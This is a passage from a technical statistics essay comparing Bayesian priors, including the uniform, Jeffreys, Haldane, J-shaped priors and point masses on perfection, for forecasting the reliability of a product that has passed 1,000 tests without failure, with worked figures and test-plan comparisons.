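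Maximising the expected gain for a fixed number of tests leads to odd priors. With one test, the optimal prior puts half the probability on a product that always works and half on one that always fails, because a single trial then shows which it is. After one success, the assessor would be certain that the product never fails. Kass and Wasserman report that for any finite number of observations, the optimal prior is concentrated on a finite set of values.

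Bernardo therefore let the number of tests, k, grow without limit, and called the expected gain in that limit the missing information. When k is large, the posterior is close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(k I(p)). For a prior density π(p), the expected gain is then approximately

½ log(k/(2πe)) + ∫ π(p) log(√I(p)/π(p)) dp,

where the π in the first term is the number 3.14. Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when π(p) is proportional to √I(p). So when p is the quantity of interest, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. A question such as whether the product will ever fail can lead to a different one.

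This derivation relies on a bell-curve approximation, which describes the posterior poorly after 1,000 successes because the posterior is highest at p = 1 and falls away on one side only. For the values of q that matter here, around 1 in 1,000, the testers would expect only about one failure, which is too few for the approximation.

Berger and colleagues also defend the Jeffreys prior by its performance in repeated use. For single-parameter models under certain regularity conditions, it is the only prior whose one-sided bounds have the stated coverage up to an error of order 1/n. For most other priors, the error is of order 1/√n. This too is a large-sample result, and it doesn't guarantee accurate coverage near p = 1. A product with q just above the Jeffreys 95% bound has a 15% chance of passing all the tests, not the 5% that the stated coverage suggests.

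### Haldane's prior

The Beta(0, 0) prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, has a density proportional to 1/(p(1-p)) and is flat in the log-odds. Novick and Hall arrived at the same prior in 1965 by requiring a prior with so little information that it gives usable answers only after a minimum amount of data. Kass and Wasserman explain that this minimum is one success and one failure for success-or-failure trials.

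The area under the density is infinite, so the prior is "improper", meaning that it is not a true probability distribution. After n successes the density is proportional to p^(n-1)/(1-p). The successes make the area near p = 0 finite, but the area near p = 1 is still infinite because each tenfold reduction in q adds about the same amount. The total stays infinite until a failure is observed.

If an assessor tries to repair the prior by ruling out values of q below some tiny limit, the forecast depends on that limit. After 1,000 successes, the chance of completing another 10,000 trials without failure is 0.62 if the limit is one in a million, 0.82 if it is one in a billion and 0.88 if it is one in a trillion. Berger and colleagues warn against this kind of repair because, when the full prior gives an improper posterior, the answer depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau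 (2008) note in *Harold Jeffreys' Theory of Probability revisited* that Jeffreys also rejected Haldane's prior.

### The rule of three

The classical rule of three provides a comparison. A product with failure probability q passes n tests with probability (1-q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q of 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. After 1,000 successes, the bound is about 0.003.

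The table lists the scales on which the three default priors are flat, as given in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013). The last row adds the J-shaped prior for comparison.

| Prior | Flat in | b | 95% upper bound on q | Chance of 10,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | p | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.09 |
| Jeffreys | arcsin √p | 1/2 | 0.0019 | 0.30 |
| Haldane | log-odds | 0 | none | none |
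| J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) | q^0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.79 |

The Jeffreys figure also appears in particle counting. *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments* (2011) obtains an upper limit of 1.92 expected events when a detector records none, whereas the rule of three gives 3.

Such gaps are much smaller once both outcomes have occurred. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) repeated its analysis with the Jeffreys prior and found results similar to those under the uniform prior. The data contained both outcomes at each of the ten interim tests in its worked example.

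### Winkler, Smith and Fryback's case for informative priors

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that no default prior is acceptable when the event of interest has never occurred. In its main example, a contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction.

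The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.018 on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues try Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1, a family that includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors and approaches Haldane's. The 95% bound is 0.018 at a = 1 and falls toward zero as a approaches 0. With fewer patients the range is wider, reaching 0.133 for 20 patients and 0.238 for 10. They conclude that an analysis can't be called objective when its result depends so much on the choice of "noninformative" prior.

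They also object that all these priors are unrealistic. Because the priors are symmetric, each gives a 50% chance that more than half of patients will react badly to a new contrast agent, which no doctor would believe. The same objection applies to certification, where a default prior gives a 50% chance that the product fails more often than it works. This particular flaw has little effect on the long-run forecast, though, because a few successes rule out such products.

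They instead ask for judgements that a specialist can make. They set the prior mean at 0.0015, the risk of the old agent, and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.0075. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.042 and 27.96 fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.00022 and the 95% bound is 0.0011, far below the rule of three's 0.018. When they keep the mean but vary the strength of the prior widely, the bound never exceeds 0.004.

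Their second example shows how a cautious bound can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. Her parents needed to know the probability that she had it, which depends on the false-positive rate.

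The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.00023. With that upper bound, Bayes's rule gives a 0.017 chance that Casey was ill (Winkler and colleagues report 0.018). A Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, based on expert advice, gives an estimated rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 0.053 chance of illness, about three times as high. Overstating the false-positive rate therefore understates the chance of illness, which is not cautious from the parents' point of view.

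In the running example, a higher q always means a lower chance of completing the service life, so this reversal can't occur. It could occur if the product were an alarm, because overestimating its false-alarm rate would give operators a reason to ignore a real alarm.

The article drew two letters, published together as Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. Browne wanted a more accurate rule of thumb for small samples, 3/(n+1.7). Eddings preferred to avoid priors and report every value of q for which the probability of a failure-free record is at least 1/k of its probability at q = 0, with k typically 8 or 32. For 1,000 successes without a failure, the upper limit would be 0.0021 with k = 8 and 0.0035 with k = 32.

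Winkler and colleagues replied that people usually have to make a decision, which requires a posterior probability. They also thought that small samples oblige people to think hard about the prior. Eddings's interval reports the evidence without adding anything to it, but it gives no forecast for the next 10,000 trials, because a forecast requires weights for the values of q inside the interval.

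### Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen's case for the uniform prior

Others accept that the default priors disagree but think one of them is right. *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) considers the case of zero events and favours the uniform prior over those with unbounded density at the observed extreme. When every test succeeds, p = 1 is already the best-fitting value. A prior with infinite density there pushes the posterior further towards 1, so the assessor may mistake the effect of the prior for evidence from the tests.

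In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) add that only two of the common default priors agree with the rule of three, the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner. Zellner's prior has a density proportional to p^p (1-p)^(1-p), which is twice as high at the ends as in the middle but finite everywhere. In the running example, it gives practically the same forecast as the uniform prior.

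Tuyl and colleagues also correct a common misuse of the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the 3 is a limit on the expected number of events in the next n trials. Some people treat it as a probable limit on the actual number, which varies around its expectation. Under the uniform prior, the chance of more than k events in the next n trials is about (1/2)^(k+1). The chance of at most three is therefore about 93.75%, and the limit must be raised to four to pass 95%, so they suggest a "rule of four" for future events.

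Agreement with the rule of three favours b = 1 for anyone who wants a Bayesian bound to match the classical one. It is a weaker reason to trust the uniform prior's forecast, because the classical method assigns no probabilities to values of q. The objection that a prior adds information also applies to the uniform prior, which starts with a 99.9% probability that q exceeds 0.001. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) finds that the conventional priors pull the posterior towards either the boundary or the middle. The pull is greatest when events are few, and it persists at every sample size. After 1,000 successes, the posterior median of q is 0.0007 under the uniform prior and 0.0002 under Jeffreys.

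The dispute extends to trials with more than two outcomes. In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) look for a single prior that works reasonably well for every quantity of interest in a model. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) argues that their proposal is inadequate when some outcomes have never occurred, and that an earlier reference prior for a single category has similar problems. He sees no reason to depart from the uniform prior.

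Defenders of reference priors reasonably answer that they want priors that carry little information, perform well in repeated use and can serve as professional conventions. They don't claim to have found the one correct description of ignorance, and say that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They also agree that Jeffreys's rule can go wrong when there are many empty categories. In their example, three observations fall into two of 1,000 categories, and the rule's prior gives those two categories a combined posterior probability of only 0.008. The uniform prior does slightly worse, at 0.005, because it adds one imaginary observation to each category, while Jeffreys's rule adds half of one.

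The argument that the two priors differ little for a single p is less convincing. The example given is 5 successes in 30 trials, where the estimates, 0.188 and 0.177, differ by much less than their uncertainty. But with no failures and a long service life, one prior's forecast is more than three times the other's.

### Kass and Wasserman's warning

Kass and Wasserman conclude that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. They regard Jeffreys's rules as reasonable when the sample is large, meaning that the data dominate the prior and the various defaults give much the same answer. A thousand tests without a failure are not a large sample in this sense, even with only one parameter, because the defaults still give different answers. For a forecast of 10,000 trials, the number of failures, here zero, is a better guide to the size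 of the sample than the number of tests.

They describe a similar difficulty in models with several levels of variation, when the data suggest that one source of variation may be close to zero. The best-fitting value is then at the edge of the possible range, and a standard default prior gives an improper posterior. Replacing it with a very spread-out proper prior doesn't help, because there is no range of spreads over which the conclusions are stable. The truncated Haldane prior behaves in the same way.

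Statisticians who generally favour default priors sometimes make an exception when the data contain no events. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) tests whether a set of counts contains more zeros than a simple model predicts. When every count is zero, it recommends replacing the Jeffreys prior for the event rate with an exponential distribution with mean 1. This has a finite density at a rate of zero, so it corresponds to b = 1. It was chosen by considering how the test should behave with such data, which already departs from a general rule.

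### Whether a principle can justify a J-shape

With a fixed number of trials, swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the model unchanged. A rule that uses only the model should therefore produce a symmetric prior, but Beta(1, 0.1) is asymmetric. The symmetric Beta(0.1, 0.1) would work just as well, though, so the choice that needs defending is b = 0.1, which none of the rules above produces.

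An assessor who can choose the scale on which to be indifferent can obtain any b. The J-shaped prior Beta(1, 0.1) is flat in the tenth root of q, but it is hard to think of a reason to be indifferent on that particular scale. A test plan that stops at the first failure breaks the symmetry between success and failure, but the resulting forecast of 0.33 is much closer to the ordinary Jeffreys value than to 0.79.

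The most promising principle is invariance to the unit of use. An engineer could count single trials or batches of 100 trials, and a small failure probability q would be about 100 times larger for batches. For the prior to have the same form in both cases, its density must be proportional to 1/q for small q. This prior makes every order of magnitude equally probable, and Jeffreys recommended its form for positive quantities such as a standard deviation. It seems a fair starting point for equipment whose failure probability could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

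But this again means b = 0, which gives no forecast without a lower limit on q. If the assessor sets the limit at 1 in 100 million, the forecast is 0.78, almost the same as for the J-shaped prior, so 0.1 is not an outlandish value. The model of the trials can't supply this limit, though. A J-shaped prior must be based on information about the product or similar ones.

Winkler and colleagues' prior for the contrast agent is an example, although they don't describe it in these terms. On the p axis it is Beta(27.96, 0.042), with an even smaller b than Singpurwalla and Lai's 0.1. In the running example it would give a forecast of 0.91. It also implies a 66% chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, which is more than a thousand times lower than the old agent's. This belief comes from the Beta formula and is more specific than the two judgements behind the prior, a mean and an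 upper limit, can support.

The same two judgements, about the average and the upper tail, also fit a very different prior, which puts 95% probability on a failure rate of 0.00118 per trial and 5% on a rate of 0.0075. Under this prior, the probability of 10,000 more trials without a failure, after 1,000 successes, is less than 1 in 100,000. The two judgements don't determine how much weight the prior gives to extremely small failure rates, so an assessor who wants to use a J-shaped prior for a long forecast has to ask about those rates directly.

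*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking an expert only whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible, which is easier than asking for a complete prior. One could apply this idea to the running example by finding the prior at which the decision would change. If approval requires a 90% chance of completing the 10,000 trials, a J-shaped prior must have b no higher than 0.044. The expert would then judge whether, among products that fail less than once in 1,000 trials, at least 74% would also fail less than once in a million.

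## Priors that give positive probability to a product that never fails

Every Beta prior gives zero probability to p = 1, so the predicted probability of failure-free operation falls to zero as the service life grows. An assessor who thinks that the product might be perfect can instead give p = 1 a point mass k and spread the remaining 1 - k over lower values. In the running example, a point mass of one half with the rest spread uniformly gives a 0.999 chance of completing the 10,000 trials without failure, compared with 0.09 under the uniform prior alone.

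The idea came out of a philosophical debate about whether observations can ever make a general law probable.

### Broad's urn

In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn containing N balls, each black or white, with every possible number of black balls equally likely. Someone draws n balls without replacing them, and all are black. Broad asked for the probability that all N are black, given this result.

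Zabell gives a short derivation. Before any draws, the chance that all N balls are black is 1/(N+1). Every number of black balls among the first n is equally likely too, so the chance that all of these are black is 1/(n+1). If all N are black, the first n must be, so the answer is the first probability divided by the second:

(n+1)/(N+1).

A product that has passed 1,000 tests and must complete 11,000 trials in all has a 0.091 probability of doing so without failure. In Laplace's example, the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years. By the same reasoning, the probability that it rises every day for another 4,000 years is only 0.56.

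Many people saw this as a fatal flaw in the attempt to explain induction by probability. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, had accepted it, and held that no finite experience makes it probable that the future will always match the past. Zabell attributes the low answer to the prior. If every number of black balls is equally likely, the law "all are black" begins with a probability of 1/(N+1). In the running example, that probability starts at 1 in 11,001, so it is still low after 1,000 successes multiply it by 1,001.

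A low probability that every item will work is sometimes right. Raúl Rueda, in a comment on the paper by Berger and colleagues, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a million. After a long run of healthy people, the next person is very likely to be healthy, but a large population is very unlikely to be entirely free of the disease. Items from a production line can behave the same way. A point mass on zero failure probability is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that the product might never fail.

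### Jeffreys, Haldane and Bernardo

Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch responded to Broad by arguing that a clearly stated law deserves a positive initial probability, which should not shrink as N grows. Jeffreys later set aside a probability k for each extreme, "all succeed" and "all fail", and spread the remaining 1 - 2k evenly over all the possible counts. After n successes, the probability that all N succeed tends, for large N, to

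(n+1)k / ((n+1)k + 1 - 2k).

With k = 1/4 this is (n+1)/(n+3), or 0.998 after 1,000 successes.

Robert and colleagues are not entirely convinced by how Jeffreys chose k. Jeffreys thought that 1/2 was too large, since it leaves no probability for the cases in between, and that 1/4 was reasonable in general but too low for this problem. He then suggested 1/4 + 1/(N+1), arguing that the extremes could occur either because of a general rule or by chance. Robert and colleagues object that this assigns some of the law's probability to the alternative to the law.

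Haldane had published a simpler version in 1932, separate from the improper prior that bears his name. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain, he put a point mass on p = 1 and a uniform distribution on the rest. Suppose each gets one half. A perfect product passes n tests for certain, while an imperfect one drawn from the uniform distribution passes with probability 1/(n+1). Passing therefore multiplies the odds on perfection by n+1, and the posterior probability of perfection is

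(n+1)/(n+2).

The uniform prior gives this same number as the probability of success on the next trial, but here it is the probability that the product never fails. The chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n+2)², or about 1 in a million after 1,000 successes, compared with 1 in 1,002 under the uniform prior alone. Wagenmakers and colleagues also correct an error in Haldane's general formula for this chance, which lacks the factor 1 - k. As printed, the formula gives a positive chance of failure even for someone who is certain that the product is perfect.

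Haldane is not always credited for the calculation. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) attributes the half-and-half prior to Jeffreys, and Wagenmakers and colleagues think that later writers on the subject forgot Haldane's contribution entirely. Jeffreys did propose a similar prior in 1933, giving probability one third each to "always", "never" and "sometimes". The first success rules out "never", and the other two have equal prior probability, so his prior leads to Haldane's answer. A point mass at p = 0 therefore doesn't change the result for a product that passes its tests.

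Bernardo (1985), in *On a famous problem of induction*, treated the finite problem as a test of whether the whole population has the characteristic, and argued that his solution improved on Jeffreys's. His prior gives probability one half to "all succeed" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining counts. For large N, the posterior probability that all succeed again tends to (n+1)/(n+2). Singpurwalla and Lai prefer this to Jeffreys's (n+1)/(n+3) because it approaches 1 faster. It does so only because Bernardo's prior gives "all succeed" a probability of one half instead of one quarter. Under both priors, the posterior probability that not all succeed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

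Singpurwalla and Lai also describe a prior that Singpurwalla and Wilson proposed in 2004 for certification testing. It has point masses at 0 and 1, and between them the density falls exponentially and then rises again. One parameter sets the size of the masses, and two others control the fall and rise. Singpurwalla and Lai recommend this prior for products that engineers have already vetted, because after only a few successes it gives a high probability that the product will never fail.

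Ten successes provide almost no evidence that a product never fails rather than failing rarely, because a product that fails once in 1,000 trials on average passes ten tests 99% of the time. An assessor can therefore be 95% sure of perfection after ten successes only if the prior gave perfection at least about 19 times as much probability as all failure rates between zero and 1 in 1,000 combined. This strong assumption is hard to defend for a vetted product, because vetting tends to remove the faults that cause frequent failures and leave those that cause rare ones.

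Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen had defended the uniform prior for records without events, but later saw a potential need for a point mass. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), they propose a slightly different way of adding one. From it they derive a posterior probability of "homogeneity", meaning that every trial has the same result, and a forecast for future trials.

### One half from reference analysis

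Jeffreys chose his point masses by judgement, whereas Berger and colleagues derive one from the general rule for reference priors. When the quantity of interest is p, that rule gives the Jeffreys prior, which has no point mass. They obtain a point mass by taking the quantity of interest to be whether all N items conform.

If enough data would settle the question, the information to be maximised is the uncertainty at the outset,

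-k log k - (1-k) log(1-k),

which is largest at k = 1/2. The rule therefore gives one half to "all conform". It spreads the other half in the shape of the ordinary reference prior, leaving out the case where all conform.

For a very large population, the posterior probability that all conform is

1/(1+f(n)), where f(n) = Γ(n+1/2) / (√π Γ(n+1)) ≈ 1/√(πn).

Here f(n) is the chance that a product drawn from the Jeffreys prior passes all n tests. It is 0.018 for n = 1,000, so the posterior probability of perfection is 0.982. For a finite population, (f(n)-f(N))/(1-f(N)) replaces f(n) in the formula.

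Their example comes from Bernardo's visit to the Galápagos. A zoologist had marked 55 tortoises on a small island, all of which had the same shell modification, and asked how probable it was that every tortoise there had it. The zoologist estimated the population at 150 to 250. Bernardo's 1985 formula gave a probability of 0.986 to 0.989. The newer prior gives 0.970 for 150 animals, 0.960 for 250, and 0.929 for an unlimited population.

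In the discussion published with the paper, Christian Robert and Dennis Lindley questioned treating N as known, since the zoologist could only estimate it. Berger and colleagues replied that manufacturers usually do know the size of a production run. An assessor can also know N for a single product if its planned service life is fixed. If N is 11,000 trials, including 1,000 tests, the formula gives a probability of 0.988 that the product completes its service life.

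Berger and colleagues also give the zoologist a 0.991 chance that the next unmarked tortoise has the modified shell. They get this figure from the ordinary reference prior, which has no point mass. The prior that produced the 0.970 would give 0.9993. Using two priors in this way in the running example would give the next trial a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure and the product a 98% chance of being perfect. Those two figures are compatible only if the product, should it be imperfect, is expected to fail about once in 35 trials. But a product that fails that often has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. Berger and colleagues regard reference priors as technical devices, each suited to one question. An assessor who needs both probabilities should take them from a single prior.

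Lindley objected to the word "objective" because he thought all statistics was subjective. The authors answered that their result depends only on the model and the data, but conceded that setting up a reference analysis involves subjectivity and that they had built in the knowledge that "all conform" is an important possibility. If the question were whether the product fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the same rule would give that claim a probability of one half and give zero probability to the product never failing.

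### What the imperfect products are like

The test results favour perfection only to the extent that an imperfect product would probably have failed. If L is the average chance that an imperfect product passes all n tests, the posterior probability of perfection is

k / (k + (1-k)L).

The assessor's beliefs about imperfect products affect the posterior probability of perfection only through L. The table uses k = 1/2 and 1,000 successes.

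| Distribution for imperfect products | L | Posterior probability of perfection | Chance of 10,000 more successes | Same chance with no point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| Jeffreys | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Beta(1000.5, 1/2) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Of the first three priors, the J-shaped one gives the highest forecast without a point mass but the lowest with one. Under the J-shaped prior, nearly half of imperfect products pass 1,000 tests, so passing is only weak evidence of perfection. For longer service lives, the forecasts fall towards the posterior probability of perfection, and the gap between them grows. Over a trillion trials, the forecast stays at 0.999 under the uniform prior but drops to 0.72 under the J-shaped prior.

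How much further testing helps also depends heavily on the prior. Halving the remaining probability that the product can fail takes about twice as many successes under the uniform distribution, four times as many under the Jeffreys prior and about 8,700 times as many under the J-shaped prior.

The last row of the table comes from another comment on the paper by Berger and colleagues, in which Girón and Moreno object that the Jeffreys distribution gives too much weight to products that nearly always fail. The hypothesis of perfection is then compared partly with alternatives that successful tests easily rule out. They replace the Jeffreys distribution with a family of distributions, Beta(m+1/2, 1/2), that are more concentrated near p = 1 as m increases from 1 to n. For the tortoises, with an unlimited population, this lowers the probability that all conform from 0.929 to between 0.869 and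 0.586. For 1,000 successes the range is 0.97 to 0.59. The lower figure barely changes with the number of tests, because a larger n permits a distribution more concentrated near p = 1.

Girón and Moreno find that the probability for the next tortoise stays at about 0.998 across the whole family. The forecast for a long service life varies much more, from 0.98 down to 0.75 in the running example.

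Berger and colleagues reply that in the problem of natural induction, nobody has reason to think values of p near 1 are more believable than others. That may be fair for tortoises but not for a product that has reached certification, because its engineers have usually spent months or years removing the faults they could find. Any faults that remain probably show up rarely. Girón and Moreno's objection is therefore stronger for certification than for the problem they were discussing.

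The point mass also reverses the earlier result that products with a low p hardly affect the forecast. Without it, Beta(1, 0.1) and Beta(0.01, 0.1) both give 0.79. With a mass of one half on perfection, the posterior probability of perfection is 0.68 if imperfect products follow Beta(1, 0.1) and 0.96 if they follow Beta(0.01, 0.1). Under Beta(0.01, 0.1), most imperfect products almost always fail, so passing even a few tests is strong evidence of perfection.

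Software engineers call part of this assumption testability. *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines testability as the probability that a program fails a test, given that it contains a fault, and shows that it is simpler to state assumptions about the whole distribution of failure rates. The table shows why a single average is not enough. An imperfect product fails half of its tests on average under both the uniform and the Jeffreys distributions, yet L is 18 times as large under Jeffreys. An assessor who can defend a value for k but no assumption about the imperfect products can use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable distribution for them.

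### How large the mass should be

A small prior probability of perfection has a large effect when the rest of the prior is uniform. If the assessor gives perfection a probability of 0.01, 1,000 successes raise it to 0.91. The forecast probability of no failures in the next 10,000 trials is then 0.92, ten times the forecast without the mass at perfection. With the Jeffreys distribution instead of the uniform, the probability of perfection rises to 0.36 and the forecast is 0.55. With the J-shaped distribution, that probability rises only to 0.02 and the forecast stays at 0.79.

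With the default of one half, the result also depends on when the assessor adopts it. Adopting it after debugging has ruled out bad products apparently makes perfection less likely. Suppose debugging has ruled out every product with p below 0.99, and the assessor gives one half to perfection and spreads the other half uniformly between 0.99 and 1. After 1,000 successes, the probability of perfection is 0.91, compared with 0.999 if the other half is spread between 0 and 1. If debugging has ruled out everything below 0.999, the probability of perfection is only 0.61, and the forecast for the service life is 0.67.

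The paradox disappears if the assessor keeps to one set of beliefs. An assessor might give perfection a probability of one half before debugging, with a uniform distribution for the rest, and then learn that p exceeds 0.99. By Bayes's rule, the probability of perfection would rise to 0.99, and after the tests it would again be 0.999. The two answers differ because one assessor assigns perfection a probability of one half before debugging and the other does so afterwards. Reference analysis does not determine which to choose, so someone has to judge how probable perfection was at a specific stage of development.

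### When "never fails" means something

In his comment on the paper by Berger and colleagues, Brunero Liseo accepts a point mass on "all conform" if that hypothesis has a distinct physical meaning. For example, the complete absence of a genetic mutation from a population is a different state from its presence in a few individuals. But often the sensible hypothesis is only that nearly all conform. Berger and colleagues reply that one should then decide how close to all is close enough, and assign a prior probability of one half to that whole range.

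The two choices give very different forecasts for a long service life. Suppose an assessor assigns probability one half to values of p above 0.999 and one half to lower values, with the Jeffreys shape within each part. After 1,000 successes, the probability that p exceeds 0.999 is 0.996, which looks as reassuring as the figures for perfection. But the probability of no failures in the next 10,000 trials is only 0.36, because many products with p above 0.999 fail once in a few thousand trials.

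Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, define a perfect program as one that executes correctly on every possible demand. They judge correctness by what users actually need rather than by a formal specification. This idea applies to any system that can fail through design faults. It is much less natural for a part that can wear out or break at random, because even a flawless design leaves some chance of failure.

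They argue for taking perfection seriously because the probability of surviving any number of demands is at least the probability of perfection. They consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. A flight-critical system that fails once in 10 million flights has only a 70% chance of never failing in that time. For a model of car that makes 3 billion trips, even a rate of one failure in a billion trips leaves only a 5% chance of no failures. Testing could hardly establish rates this low, but a justified 90% probability of perfection would guarantee at least a 90% chance of no failures in both cases.

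They think a claim that a product will never fail is plausible in only a few situations. One is a very simple program that has been thoroughly checked, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is when the claim covers only one kind of failure and a formal proof rules it out, such as deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other forever. They report that most practitioners would consider the chance of perfection negligible for a large telephone exchange or a popular word processor. A default prior probability of one half would be far too high for such products.

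An assessor can give positive probability to the claim that a product never fails dangerously, even if it sometimes fails harmlessly. In a discussion comment, Zabell points out that if three results are possible and only two have occurred, the record should also raise the probability that the third never occurs. For a product, the three results might be success, harmless failure and dangerous failure, so a record containing only the first two should raise the probability that it never fails dangerously.

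If p is a long-run fraction, p = 1 is a weaker claim than "never fails". Wagenmakers and colleagues note that a sequence with several failures in its first ten trials and none afterwards still has a long-run success rate of 1. Under the standard trial model, independent trials with p = 1 produce no failures, so the difference has no practical effect. It matters when the order of the results is informative, as it is for faults that depend on the date or on how long the product has been running.

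Testing also cannot rule out such a fault if it ends before the fault would appear. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) revives an argument of Karl Popper's that if two hypotheses both imply the observed results, Bayes's rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In the paper's version of Popper's example, one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Seeing white swans in Raleigh, however many, does not favour the first hypothesis over the second. In the running example, a product whose 12-bit counter overflows on the 4,096th use is certain to pass 1,000 tests, as a perfect product is. If the assessor thought the counter fault a tenth as probable as perfection before the tests, it is still a tenth as probable after them.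 The 0.999 in the table depends on a trial model that excludes the counter fault from the start.

Martin and colleagues propose a method without a prior, which rates how compatible each value of p is with the test results. A claim gains support only if every value that contradicts it is less than fully compatible. After 1,000 successes, every failure probability up to about 1 in 2,700 is fully compatible under their formula (the text of the paper implies 1 in 1,000). The claim that p is exactly 1 therefore has no support. No finite number of successes can change this, so evidence that the product never fails has to come from outside the tests.

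Bertolino and Strigini suggest looking for evidence for such a prior in how many similar programs the same company has produced and how many of them turned out to be free of defects. For a claim that rests on formal proof, they would want to know how often similar proofs had missed defects in similar programs. They found that hardly anyone was collecting such figures.

They also warn against relying on a probability of perfection alone, because it does not show how unreliable the product is if it is not perfect. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that caused a synchronisation error in more than 1 in 100 start-ups. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and they point out that a single realistic test would have revealed such a fault.

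## Tests required and the chance that a substandard product passes

One can also compare priors by the mistakes they lead to. Approving a product once the posterior probability of some claim reaches 95% amounts to running a fixed number of tests and approving the product if none fails. For a given number of tests, the probability that a product passes depends only on p, so it can be calculated without a prior.

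Suppose the requirement is a 95% posterior probability that p is at least 0.99. The 1,000 successes in the running example meet this requirement under every prior compared here, but the number of tests needed to meet it varies widely from prior to prior.

### Test counts for one requirement

The classical rule requires enough tests that a product with p = 0.99 would pass them all at most 5% of the time. This takes 299 tests, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.05.

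With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that p is below 0.99 is 0.99^(n+1), so 298 tests are enough. With the L-shaped Beta(1/2, 1) prior, the exponent is n+1/2, and 298 tests are still needed. As the first parameter of the L-shaped prior shrinks towards zero, its rule approaches the classical one. The Jeffreys and J-shaped priors have no such simple formula, but numerical calculation gives 191 tests for Jeffreys and 58 for the J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1).

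The last prior puts half its probability on p = 1 and spreads the other half uniformly. Before testing, the probability that a product passes n tests and has p below 0.99 is ½ × 0.99^(n+1)/(n+1). The probability that it passes at all is ½ + ½ × 1/(n+1). Dividing the first by the second gives

0.99^(n+1)/(n+2),

which drops below 5% at n = 16.

| Basis for the plan | Tests without failure | Pass rate, p just under 0.99 | Pass rate, p = 0.95 | Pass rate, p = 0.999 |
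|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | 299 | 5% | under 0.01% | 74% |
| Uniform | 298 | 5% | under 0.01% | 74% |
| L-shaped Beta(1/2, 1) | 298 | 5% | under 0.01% | 74% |
| Jeffreys | 191 | 15% | under 0.01% | 83% |
| J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) | 58 | 56% | 5% | 94% |
| Half on p = 1, half uniform | 16 | 85% | 44% | 98% |

By the classical standard, 58 successes show only that p is at least 0.95, and 16 show only that it is at least 0.83. But longer plans reject more good products. The classical plan rejects 26% of products with p = 0.999, although these fail only a tenth as often as the requirement allows.

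The pattern for the Beta priors holds at a stricter threshold. Showing that p is at least 0.999 takes 2,994 tests with the uniform prior, 1,920 with Jeffreys and 580 with the J-shape. A product just under the threshold again passes 5%, 15% and 56% of the time, respectively. When n is large, the posterior for nq, where q = 1 − p, is close to a gamma distribution with shape b, so the pass rate at the threshold depends only on b.

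The prior with a point mass requires 18 tests for a threshold of 0.999, and the same number for 0.999999 or for the claim that p is exactly 1. A product with p just under 0.999 passes those 18 tests 98% of the time. Almost all of the assurance comes from the half of the prior placed on p = 1, and the tests mainly remove products that fail often.

### A choice of prior in vehicle testing

Engineers who test driver-assistance systems face the same choice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) examines ways to shorten the road tests of an automatic emergency brake. The danger in its example is that the system brakes for no reason and another car hits the vehicle from behind. If A is the highest acceptable rate of such events per kilometre, the classical plan requires driving -ln(α)/A kilometres without one, where α is the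 permitted chance that an unacceptable system passes.

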